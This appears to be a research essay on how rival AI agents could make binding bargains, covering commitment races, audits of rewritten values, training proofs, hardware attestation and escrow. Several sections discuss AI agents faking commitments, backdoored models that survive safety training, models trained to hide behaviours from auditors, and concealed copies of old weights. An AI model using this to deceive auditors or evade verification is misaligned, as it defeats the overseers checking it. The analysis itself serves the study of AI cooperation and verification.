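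An accuracy of 88% is well above the detection rates of about 58% and 48% that would deter B and A from cheating, but the figures are not directly comparable. Nobody had written these programs to deceive a reader, as a dishonest agent would. The overall score also combines missed defectors with false alarms, and a false alarm about an honest agent could start a needless war.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents using the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten successive games, each agent could inspect its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Only agents instructed to deceive often wrote code mainly to mislead, and they did not substantially outperform their opponents. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first game. They did so much less afterwards, when they could instead respond to the history of play, which agents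 in a one-off lottery do not have.

Glass (2026) replaced programs with short written strategies in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. Claude Opus 4.6 read nine of them in all 81 pairings and decided whether one player, following its strategy, would share a sum with the other or keep it all. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The strategies that shared only with suitable partners earned more than those that always shared or always kept everything. Glass selected this small set of strategies, so the high agreement may not carry over to texts written to exploit a reader's mistakes.

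One of Glass's strategies shared if and only if the other player would share with it. When two such strategies meet, their text is consistent with both players sharing and with both keeping everything. The model chose sharing, and Glass attributes that choice to the model rather than to the strategy. Two agents that each promised to rewrite themselves if the other would do so might therefore go to war if one model interprets their promises and settle if another does.

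An agent might also judge a partner by how similar the two are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports a prisoner's dilemma in which nine models each received a score for their similarity to the other player. Most went from never cooperating when the score was 0% to always cooperating when it was 100%. However, the score was only a number in the prompt, and an agent that could fake a high score could leave its partner bound by the lottery while staying free itself.

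*CoopEval* (2026) had models propose binding contracts to test whether they could write the commitments themselves. In a trust game, Claude's proposals would have made cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. Since the agents could vote on the proposals, one good contract was often enough for all of them.

### Delay and commitment races

Even a well-written conditional commitment can fail if the agents learn about each other's commitments too late. In an example from a 2026 Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has.

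The same thing could happen with the odds of a lottery. Suppose A locks in a demand for a 70% chance of winning and B locks in a demand for 50%. B would have accepted a 30% chance rather than fight, and A would have accepted 50%, but the two demands add up to 120%, so the agents fight. An agent that expects its opponent to give way to an early demand has a reason to commit quickly, and if both agents reason this way, they enter a commitment race.

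The Center's agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make them all better off whatever their original strategies were. One example is Clifton's simulated conflict, which agents fall back on when ordinary bargaining fails. A and B could then keep their incompatible demands and hold a 60:40 draw instead of fighting.

This makes disagreement less harmful, so it may also lead agents to demand more. The Center expects an agent to join such a scheme only if joining won't encourage its opponent to demand more, and defines this condition in two ways. Under participation independence, A's demands are the same as they would be if B had not joined. Under foreknowledge independence, they are the same as if A had known before setting them that B would not join. If A demands 60% whether or not B joins, but would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance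 that B would stay out, A's demand meets the first condition but not the second.

Timing also matters for surrogate goals. An agent builds a successor that cares about a new goal slightly more than the original one, so that an opponent will direct its threats at the new goal. If the opponent carries out a threat, the original goal is unharmed. The Center suggests that this may work only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. A successor that already has the goal stands to lose from threats, so it has a reason not to inflate its demands. If the original agent sets the demands first, it lacks this reason, because it knows that any threat will fall on something it doesn't yet care about. The Center considers the matter unsettled, partly because it is unclear whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

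The agents should agree on the lottery's odds before they rewrite themselves, because making B willing to accept a loss can weaken its threat to fight. A surrogate goal, by contrast, should leave B's demands and concessions unchanged.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* models these timing problems by dividing the interaction into two phases. The first phase ends at T, the first time that both agents know which program the other has committed to for the bargaining itself. After T, the agents state their demands and what they will do if they can't agree. Before T, they can commit to some features of their programs, develop new abilities or decide how much to learn about each other. A and B might use this earlier phase to commit to honouring any draw they later agree to, without yet setting its odds.

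An agent may choose not to learn about its opponent's commitments for a while. If B blocks news of A's 70% demand, A can't influence B by making that demand early and has less reason to do so. But A can block news of B's demands for the same reason, and both may then lock in incompatible demands without seeing each other's. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, so they may never reach the good outcomes that exist under the folk theorem.

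### Rewriting in small steps

If the agents can't all bind themselves at once, they might take turns. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players give up options one at a time and verify each step before the next. Each player continues because doing so leads the other to continue, so the schedule must never make it profitable to stop. Such a schedule doesn't always exist, and finding out whether one does can be computationally very hard. If players can also rule out particular ways of randomizing between actions, which may be practical for agents made of code, cooperation is always attainable.

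Agents gain little by raising their penalties in small steps. B needs a penalty of 0.28 to concede, and with 0.27 it would still fight after losing. If A and B take turns raising their penalties, the early steps carry no risk but provide no protection. The first agent to reach its threshold is then bound alone until the other reaches its own.

Delegation is easier to divide into small steps. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the forces that the two agents still command. If B hands a tenth of its forces to a subagent that will respect the draw, its chance drops from 40% to 37.5%, and its value from fighting drops from 0.28 to about 0.26. A then hands over a tenth of its own forces, which restores the original odds. If both keep handing over a tenth of what they have left, neither takes a large risk at any step. But because the odds are the same after each round, the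 loser will still want to fight until its remaining forces are too weak to take the site.

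## Checking that an AI system's values have been rewritten

Before the draw, B has to decide whether A has really bound itself. This comes down to four claims:

1. A carried out the training that it declared.
2. The training gave A the disposition to accept a loss.
3. The altered system is the one that will act after the draw.
4. No unaltered copy can take its place, and no owner can restore one.

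Each claim needs its own evidence. B would be the only side bound if A trained a model exactly as declared but the model would still fight, or if the model conceded in every test but an older version still commanded A's forces.

### How sure B has to be

B doesn't need to be certain. It expects 0.40 if both sides honour the lottery, 0.28 from war and 0.112 if it alone is bound. If x is the chance that A is truly bound, B gains by going ahead when

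0.40x + 0.112(1 − x) > 0.28.

This holds when x is above 0.168/0.288, or about 58%. A's payoffs are 0.60, 0.42 and 0.252, so A needs to be only about 48% sure of B.

The 58% applies to all four claims together. If they are independent and equally likely to be true, B must be about 87% sure of each to prefer the lottery to war. At 80% each, the chance that all four hold is 41%, and B should fight. At 90% each, the chance is 66%, and the lottery is worth about 0.30 to B, slightly more than war. The claims may not be independent, since one piece of compromised hardware could undermine the evidence for several of them.

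### Source code and weights

Game-theoretic programs such as DupocBot can reason about an opponent because the opponent's source code sets out how it chooses. A neural network's source code, by contrast, mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to an instruction such as "concede if you lose".

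With A's weights, B could run the model on any input and check whether two copies are identical, so a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself would work as well for weights as for code. But B could not tell from the weights what a large model would do in situations B hadn't tried. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this opacity makes war between AI systems and humans more likely, because each side may misjudge the other's strength. In the lottery, this opacity is a problem even when both sides agree about their strength, because they may still disagree about whether the loser will concede.

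Delegation avoids part of the problem, because the subagent that commands A's forces can be a short conventional program that B can read. B would still have to check that this program controls the forces.

### Proving that the training took place

The most direct check is for someone else to repeat the training and compare the results, but different processors round and add numbers in slightly different ways, so two honest runs don't match exactly. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much honest runs differ and uses this as the limit for an audit. After the trainer commits to a record of its run on a blockchain, a random draw picks the parts that a committee will repeat. The committee compares gradients, the quantities that determine how each step changes the weights, and rejects the run if they differ by more than the limit.

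In tests on language, image-recognition and image-generating models, this procedure caught every attack the researchers tried. On the language model Qwen3, it added 14.3% computational overhead. Under fixed training settings, it rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. If that rate applied separately to each of 20 checks, an honest agent would fail the audit about 10% of the time. A needless war leaves B 0.12 worse off than an honoured lottery, so these failed audits would lower B's payoff by about 0.01 on average.

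Su and colleagues assume that most of the committee is honest and aim to detect only deviations that show up in the gradients. Their method also makes the starting model and training data public. That may suit a company that has hired someone to train an open model, but an agent that published its starting weights would give its rival a complete copy of itself.

The trainer can also produce the evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which software on the trainer's computers signs a record of every update, with a compact fingerprint of the weights, and recomputes a random sample of the updates. The system slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. Recomputing 1% of the updates was enough to catch nearly all tampering with the training data on the scale that earlier research had found harmful.

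At that rate, recomputation alone would have a 1% chance of catching a single false update and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. Fine-tuning usually takes far fewer updates than training a model from scratch, so two agents could feasibly recompute all of them. A harder problem is that the practical version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter this program, which may be too optimistic if the trainer is an AI system good at attacking software.

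Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics instead to let a trainer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its data or weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies them to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one training step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the proving time at about a thousand times that of the step itself.

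The prover also has to commit to the numbers used in the computation, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. If every step needed both, a thousand one-example steps on the slowest model would take about nine days. That delay might be acceptable before a draw over something valuable, if neither side's strength changes much in the meantime. Xia and colleagues also list a newer system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs.

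However, low-rank adaptation, the kind of training that takes the least computation to prove, is also among the easiest to undo. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so deleting the added ones restores the old agent.

### Testing for the intended disposition

B can test A's new model by putting it in simulated disputes that it loses. B should choose these tests only after A has committed to the final weights, or A could train the model to pass them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of how well a committed model performs on data that the auditor chose afterwards. The computation it requires does not depend on how long the training took. According to Xia and colleagues, proving the main operations of one 512-token test took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, ZkAudit, in which auditors can ask for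 the result of any calculation on the committed model and its training data.

These proofs guarantee that the test results are genuine, but the model might still behave differently when the loss is real. Su and colleagues found that an attack could change a model's answers to chosen inputs while barely changing its average benchmark scores. B cares about one rare situation, which a test may not reproduce convincingly.

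*Sleeper Agents* (2024) also provides evidence that later training can leave earlier dispositions in place. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave harmfully only when a certain cue appeared, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Similarly, an agent trained to accept a loss might concede in situations like those in its training but still fight in others.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant behaviour in it that no feasible test of its outputs will reveal. B therefore can't rule out planted behaviour by testing a finished model, and for some simple kinds of model, inspecting the weights doesn't help either. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular model has such behaviour, or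 that fine-tuning would create it by accident.

A record of A's training helps B only if it covers the whole of that training, including the choice of data. A proof of only the latest fine-tuning takes A's earlier weights as its starting point, and those weights may already contain the planted behaviour. Two sides that train a successor together face a similar problem, because either could sabotage it.

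*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well auditors can find hidden behaviour that is not designed to be mathematically undetectable. Each test model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to admit it. This training made the models confess much less often, but the behaviours remained, so asking an agent whether it will concede is a poor test. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding, succeeding if any of them was right.

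The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools. On the group of models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool did much better than ordinary conversation.

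Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that A is honest, and that B's audit never accuses an honest agent. If the audit would catch a dishonest A 35.5% of the time, a clean result raises B's confidence that A is honest to 61%, which is just enough for B to go ahead. With a detection rate of 58.0%, a clean result raises it to 70%, but with a rate of 22.2%, only to 56%.

The even odds at the start may be too generous, though, because A knows how good the audit is. A does better by being honest only if the audit has more than a 48% chance of detecting cheating, and only the most successful tools in *AuditBench* reached that level. With a weaker audit, B should expect A to cheat.

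B's task is easier in one respect, because B already knows that it is looking for a willingness to fight after a loss. Sheshadri and colleagues found that forming the right hypothesis was often harder than confirming it, and their auditor had to work out what kind of behaviour to look for. More capable auditors may also do better than Haiku 4.5. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviour implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that develops more diffusely.

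Audits can also find faults that a model does not have. One tool in *AuditBench* alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest. Models altered this way often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor did worse with the tool than without it. A false report could lead B to attack an agent that would have honoured the draw.

### Identifying the system that will act

Even if B is satisfied with the model it has tested, it still needs to know that A will use that model. The usual method is to compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. The same hash must appear in the proof of training, in the audit and on the machine that commands A's forces, or the evidence may come from different models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing such hashes on GPUs, which can handle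 very large models, and linking them to hardware attestation.

In hardware attestation, a processor measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works for AI models. A remote party receives signed reports from the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the reports pass inspection.

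Xia and colleagues note that trusted execution environments are fast, whereas zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation to produce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the main limitation of trusted execution environments as their lack of support for several GPUs at once. Blackwell hardware, however, also encrypts the links between GPUs, so the protection can now cover a model that runs on several of them.

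*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that a successful check is evidence that the machine started with the approved software. A could pass the check before the draw and then start a different model if it lost. B therefore needs new reports until the handover is complete, and there must be a consequence if they stop. B also needs evidence that A's forces take orders only from the attested machine, which the machine's own report can't provide.

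Both sides must also trust the manufacturer. Rival companies might accept the same supplier, but rival states may not. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post, points out that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms-control talks. Each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using separate devices, inspected by both sides, to intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Nobody has yet built suitable versions of many of these devices or tested them thoroughly.

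### Unaltered copies and the people who own them

Even if every report about the attested machine is accurate, A could keep its old weights somewhere else. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Even if A can show B that it has deleted one copy, it can't show that it never made another. A may not know whether another copy exists, since its developer could have kept a backup from before the rewriting.

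A stored copy can't do anything until someone runs it, so inspectors can instead look for the hardware needed to run it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes several ways to do this, such as counting chips by their unique identifiers or comparing a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. It may be easy to check that a site can prevent chip theft, but harder to check that it can protect model weights.

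Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared computing. Inspectors would verify that known data centres are doing only the work their owners report, and then look for hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. These methods need less new technology than technical checks, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

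All of this is designed for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Running one copy of an old model, or removing a few added weights, takes far less computing power. Inspectors could therefore miss a copy that was able to order an attack. If A needed many copies to fight a war, inspectors would have a better chance of finding the hardware.

The danger also depends on what an old copy of the system could do. If A's forces obeyed only the altered system, the copy might have a 5% chance of winning a war, and fighting would be worth 0.035 to it. If A's owner could put the copy in charge, its chance would be the full 60%, and fighting would be worth 0.42. The owner's own values have not changed and it may want the prize as much as ever, so verifying the agent would then be of little use unless something also stopped the owner from replacing it.

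### When verification is good enough

An optimist could reply that the parties only need enough verification to make the lottery better than war. Very capable AI systems might inspect each other far more closely than states can, and a large operation is hard to conceal. If war would be disastrous, both sides should tolerate considerable doubt.

The arithmetic supports this. If B has the same chance w of winning the draw and winning a war, the confidence it needs in A is

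(1 − w)(1 − d)/(1 − w(1 − d)),

where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. With the 60:40 odds used so far, the requirement changes as follows:

| Share destroyed by war | Confidence that B needs in A | Chance of detection that deters A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 78% |
| 30% | 58% | 48% |
| 60% | 29% | 21% |
| 90% | 6% | 4% |

If war would destroy 60% of the prize, even the 22.2% average for the hardest models in *AuditBench* would be just enough to deter A. If war would destroy only 10%, none of the tools would be enough.

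B can also ask for better odds to offset its doubts about A. If B is only 50% sure of A, it would refuse a 40% chance of winning the draw but accept anything above about 44%. Raising B's chance from 40% to 44% increases the confidence that A needs in B from 48% to 56%. When war destroys 30% of the prize and the two sides trust each other equally, they can find odds that both accept as long as that trust exceeds about 53%.

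But the detection rates come from experiments in which the researchers decided what to hide. A real opponent would lie about whatever is hardest to check, so B's protection is only as good as its weakest method of checking. No one has measured a detection rate for hidden copies of a model, so B would have to rely on its own estimate of how well A can keep a secret.

B also should not treat generous odds as a sign of good faith. An honest A loses 0.01 for each percentage point of its chance of winning that it gives up. An A that plans to fight if it loses the lottery gives up only 0.0058 per point if its plan goes undetected, because it still expects 0.42 from the war. A dishonest agent can therefore offer B better odds than an honest one for the same expected loss.

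## Which kinds of power and resources can be placed in escrow

Escrow can work without either side knowing what the other wants. Once A and B have each deposited something with a custodian, the loser may still want the prize just as much, but fighting for it would put more at risk or the loser would have fewer resources to fight with. This suits agents whose values are hard to inspect, because it is usually easier to count chips in a warehouse than to find a disposition in a neural network. But escrow works only for certain assets, and some important kinds of power can't be deposited.

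### What an asset needs

An asset suitable for escrow meets four requirements:

1. The depositor really loses the use of it.
2. The other side can verify that the deposit is complete.
3. The asset keeps its value for as long as the custodian holds it.
4. The custodian can release or destroy it on an agreed condition.

| Asset | Does the depositor lose its use? | Can the other side check it? | Does it keep its value? | Can a custodian release or destroy it? |
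|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and tokens | Yes, once they leave its account | Yes, the amount is easy to count | Mostly, though inflation or a war may reduce it | Yes, in any amount |
| Computing hardware | Yes, if the custodian moves it or cuts the power | Partly, because inspectors can count only the chips they find | No, newer chips soon outperform it | Yes |
| Model weights | No, the owner can keep a copy | No, nobody can prove that other copies don't exist | Only until better models appear | It can publish them, but can't delete hidden copies |
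| Weapons | Yes, if they are out of reach | Partly, because some may be hidden | For some years, with maintenance | Yes |
| Territory | Only if someone else occupies or administers it | Yes, its extent is visible | Usually | It can hand the land over, but rarely destroy it |
| Know-how | No, the owner still has it | No | Until rivals learn it | It can only disclose it |
| Future income | No, it doesn't exist yet | No | Unknown | Only after the income arrives |

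Money comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and a smart contract can hold tokens without a human custodian. But a forfeit counts towards f only to the extent that the lottery's loser would still care about it after winning a fight for the prize. If the prize would let its holder make or seize whatever it needs, losing the money may not matter much.

Hardware loses value quickly. Suppose B deposits chips worth 0.28 that lose 30% of their value each year. After one year they are worth about 0.20, which is too little to deter B if its chance of winning a war is still 40%. To have 0.28 at risk after two years, B would have to deposit chips worth 0.57 at the start.

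Depositing model weights is a poor way to stop an agent from using them, because it can keep a copy. The weights may still serve as collateral if the agent values being the only one to have them. B could give the custodian its weights with instructions to publish them if B defects. B would then lose its exclusive access even if it had kept a copy. The custodian would have to test the model to check that B had deposited the right one. Some kinds of know-how could serve in the same way. Software companies, for example, deposit source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to a customer if the company goes out of business.

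Giving up know-how is much harder than disclosing it. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) lists resolve, training, morale, knowledge and experience among the capabilities that a state typically can't transfer. An AI agent might delete what it knows, but it would have trouble proving it had deleted every copy. But Chadefaux argues that such capabilities matter mainly in combination with material ones. In one formula he suggests, power is the product of the two, each raised to some exponent. If both exponents are one-half, an agent that deposits three-quarters of its hardware and keeps all its know-how still has half its power.

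### The prize, the collateral and the means of fighting

Before the draw, the agents can deposit the prize, collateral, or the weapons and other resources they would need to fight. Each kind of deposit changes a different part of the compliance condition, k + f ≥ q(1 − d).

If a custodian holds the prize, the loser can't keep it, and neither side has the advantage of possession. In the earlier example, holding the site adds 0.1 to a side's chance of victory. If the custodian passes the site straight to A, B needs to have only 0.21 at risk instead of 0.35.

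A custodian could also destroy the prize if the loser attacks. If B expected this to happen nine times in ten, fighting would be worth only 0.028 to B. The rule has to take effect only at the draw, because applying it from the start would weaken B's original threat to fight and give A less reason to offer B a lottery.

The destruction should also be automatic, because A might have nothing to gain by destroying the prize once B had attacked. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling writes that the central difficulty with many threats is that nobody wants to carry them out when the time comes. In his example, a person who visibly carries explosives may deter an attacker better by giving up control over whether they go off.

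Collateral is simpler to check because A only needs to know that B has deposited assets worth at least 0.28 to it, not what else B owns.

With weapons, by contrast, the collateral needed depends on how many B has kept. If depositing its weapons cuts B's chance of victory from 0.4 to 0.1, fighting is worth 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to B, and collateral of 0.07 is enough. But if B has hidden enough weapons to keep a 25% chance, it needs 0.175 at risk, and 0.07 won't deter it. A war with fewer weapons may also destroy less of the prize. If d fell from 0.3 to 0.1, B would need 0.09 at risk even if it had hidden nothing.

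When only B disarms, A becomes harder to deter. A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, so A now needs collateral of 0.63. As long as the two chances add up to 1, the two amounts still total 0.7. To reduce both, the custodian can take weapons from each side and return only the winner's after the draw. The loser would then face a fully armed opponent. The last row of the table assumes that this would leave B with a 10% chance and A, which is stronger, with a 20% chance:

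| Arrangement | Collateral B needs | Collateral A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their weapons | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Only B deposits weapons | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Both deposit weapons and only the winner gets them back | 0.07 | 0.14 |

### How much each side deposits, and for how long

The stronger side needs to post more collateral because, if it loses the draw, it has a better chance of taking the prize by force. It might object that it is less likely to lose, but the collateral has to deter it in the case where it does.

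If neither side defects, each eventually gets its collateral back and loses only the use of it in the meantime. Suppose the owner loses 5% of the asset's value per year this way. A then loses 0.021 a year on a deposit of 0.42, and B loses 0.014 a year on a deposit of 0.28. The lottery is worth 0.18 more than war to A and 0.12 more to B, so each side's losses equal its gain after about eight and a half years.

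A deposit deters the loser only while the custodian holds it. If B loses the lottery and gets its 0.28 back a year later, when its chance of winning a fight is still 40%, it has the same reason to fight as it had before the deposit. The custodian must keep the deposit until something else has weakened the loser, such as the winner's growing hold on the site. If B's chance falls by ten percentage points a year, the custodian can safely reduce the deposit to 0.21 after one year, 0.14 after two and 0.07 after three. If holding the site doesn't strengthen the winner, the custodian may have to keep the whole deposit indefinitely.

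The agents can deposit less if they also audit each other. An agent that falsely claims to have rewritten itself then risks being caught before the draw, in addition to losing its deposit if it loses the draw and fights. Suppose each side's audit has a 35.5% chance of exposing such a lie, the rate Sheshadri and colleagues measured for ordinary conversation. If exposure leads to war and the return of all deposits, a deposit of about 0.17 from each side makes honesty the better choice. Without audits, the agents need to deposit 0.28 and 0.42. This reduction disappears if a real opponent hides its intentions better than the models in the experiment did.

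### When the prize is nearly all that the parties own

An agent may not own enough to make its promise believable. Suppose A and B each have assets worth only 0.1 apart from the prize. Putting these in escrow deters the loser of the lottery from fighting only if its chance of winning a war is below about 14%. To get below that level, the weaker side would have to give up most of its means of fighting, and the stronger side even more. If they own nothing apart from the prize, the loser will concede only if it has no chance of winning a war.

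A second object in dispute can help. Schelling imagines two projects, each of which costs 3 and must be carried out by one party alone. Each project is worth 2 to the first party and 4 to the second. If they negotiate over the projects separately, the second party has to do both, because the first would lose by doing either. If the second party can threaten to abandon both unless the first does one, the first will spend 3 on one project to get the benefits of both, which are worth 4 to it. Two agents that dispute several indivisible objects, rather than just one, could likewise let the loser of one draw have another object, which would raise k.

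The winner could instead pay the loser out of what the prize earns. If A paid 0.28 after winning and B paid 0.42 after winning, the loser would do as well by conceding as by fighting. The lottery would still be worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, because the payments cancel out on average. But the winner would be paying from income it didn't have when it made the promise.

Forethought points out that escrow can't hold wealth that doesn't yet exist. For example, advanced AI might make resources in space enormously valuable. If governments auction those resources, people can put present wealth in escrow, and the winner of a deal can use it to bid. But a government might instead give every citizen tradable claims to the stars. If those claims made up most of the economy, any earlier deposit would be tiny by comparison.

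The same problem could arise with a prize that makes its holder far richer. If everything an agent owns today is worth 1% of the prize, depositing all of it will deter the agent only if its chance of winning a war is below about 1.4%. A contract over future income might make up the difference, but Forethought notes that most common-law jurisdictions generally don't let people assign income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. If the agent is a state, no court could force it to pay.

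### Hostages

The oldest deposits were hostages. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling recalls that ancient enemies exchanged them to make their promises believable. A ruler who broke an agreement endangered a member of his own family, so the other side didn't have to rely on his good faith.

Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) considers a supplier that hesitates to build equipment useful only for one customer's orders, since the customer could later cancel. The customer can reassure the supplier by posting something it will lose if it cancels. Williamson argues that such commitments mostly involve investments that are specialized and hard to reverse, because a party that backs out can't recover their value elsewhere.

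A good hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it up and little to the party that holds it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send as a hostage the daughter the other court would less like to keep. Suppose B leaves directly with A an asset worth 0.28 to B and 0.20 to A. A could gain 0.20 by falsely accusing B of defecting. A would have no such incentive if it had no use for the asset, or if the agreement called for the asset to be destroyed. But if the asset were destroyed, A would get no compensation if B did attack.

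Some assets can serve as collateral without being handed over. Schelling compared mutual nuclear deterrence to an exchange of hostages, since each side can destroy the other's cities without having to hold them. Forethought cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, as an example of how two powers might deliberately stay vulnerable to each other so that neither is tempted to break a deal. Forethought also suggests that each power could build an AI system with the means to damage its builder and instructions to do so if the builder defects. This would turn immovable property, such as a power grid or a data centre, into collateral. The other side would have to inspect the system closely, because a fake would look much the same until someone defected.

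### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux makes the strongest case for depositing the means of fighting. In the standard account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because a rising one can't promise to remain moderate once it is stronger. Chadefaux asks why the rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength.

In his model, two states bargain over a territory in two periods, and either can end the bargaining with a war that damages both. Suppose they value both periods equally, and the rising state's chance of winning a war will increase from 30% to 70%. If the declining state fights at once, it has a 70% chance of holding the whole territory for both periods, which is worth 1.4 minus the damage from war. If it waits, it can get at most the whole territory now and a later settlement based on a 30% chance of victory. That is worth 1.3 minus the same damage, so it attacks.

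Chadefaux then lets the states also bargain over their military resources. If the rising state gives up enough of them to keep its future chance of winning a war at 60% or less, the declining state can get at least 1.4 minus the cost of war by waiting, and no longer gains by attacking. He proves that in this version war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise be.

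The proof assumes that the two states know everything relevant about each other and can divide and transfer resources as finely as they like. It also assumes that a small transfer changes the odds only slightly and that military resources have no other use. Some capabilities violate these conditions because they come in large units. A state with one nuclear weapon, for instance, can't give up a tenth of it. Its rival may be too afraid if the state keeps the weapon, but the state may be too weak without it.

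Giving up power also weakens a state against everyone else. In Chadefaux's three-player example, a state that appeases one neighbour gets worse terms from another, so it may prefer to fight the first. A and B could let the custodian return weapons if a third party attacks, but then someone has to judge whether an attack is real. Domestic politics is another obstacle. In 1930, a gunman shot Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi after his government signed a naval agreement that nationalists saw as a betrayal. A new leader may also abandon a predecessor's concessions.

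States have nevertheless bargained over power many times. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, which it could not have replaced quickly. In contrast, when France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, it kept control of them and could end the withdrawal whenever it wanted. Its commander, General Joffre, later reversed the order.

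### How a concession changes the next bargain

The opposite problem is that an agent that gives up power may face new demands. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide a territory. Each state's military strength depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. One state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war.

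In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Suppose the proposing state starts with 60%, each round is worth 90% as much as the one before, and war would cost its opponent 30% of the total value at stake. The proposer can then take another 3% of the total territory each round without making war worthwhile for the opponent, which has no territory left after 14 rounds. Fearon calls this gradual advance "salami tactics", a term he takes from Schelling.

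Where defence is easy, a small loss of territory has little effect on the odds of winning a war, and almost any starting division leads through a series of concessions to a stable balance. If a small loss has a large effect, the larger state usually ends up with everything or nearly everything. In both cases the states avoid war, provided that the odds don't jump suddenly, as they might when one side gains control of a mountain pass. Powell later found that if war destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, war is certain only when the odds jump by at least d/(1 − d). If d is 0.3, that is about 43 percentage points.

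Escrow avoids part of Fearon's problem, because the power goes to a custodian instead of the rival. But if B deposits its weapons before A does, and its chance of winning drops to 10%, war is worth only 0.07 to B. A can then insist on a lottery that gives B little more than a 7% chance. As with rewriting, the agents should therefore fix the odds first, then make their deposits at the same time or in small matching steps.

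If the loser's weapons stay locked up after the draw, the winner could also use its own returned weapons to demand the loser's other property. Ideally, the custodian would return enough weapons for the loser to defend itself but not enough for it to take the prize. Such an amount exists only if defence is much easier than attack. If the side that strikes first usually wins a conflict between AI systems, the loser could just as easily use weapons returned for defence to attack.

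### Weapons storage in Nepal

After Nepal's civil war, both sides put weapons in storage. The state and Maoist rebels made peace in November 2006, after ten years of fighting and more than 13,000 deaths. The Maoist army moved into seven main camps and 21 satellite camps. From January 2007, it stored its weapons in containers at the main camps, except for a small number used to guard the sites. The Nepal Army agreed to store an equal number of its own.

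The Maoists kept the keys to the containers that held their weapons. The United Nations registered the weapons and watched over them with cameras, alarms and fewer than 200 unarmed monitors. The monitors couldn't have stopped the Maoists from taking the weapons back, so the deposit mainly ensured that everyone would know if they did.

Nobody could show that the deposit was complete. The UN registered 3,475 Maoist weapons and eventually verified 19,602 fighters, more than five for each weapon, which raised suspicions that the Maoists had hidden some weapons. But in a video that emerged in 2009, the Maoist leader Prachanda told his followers that they had inflated their numbers and had only 7,000 to 8,000 fighters. On that count there was about one weapon for every two fighters, so the stored arms could have been most of what the rebels had.

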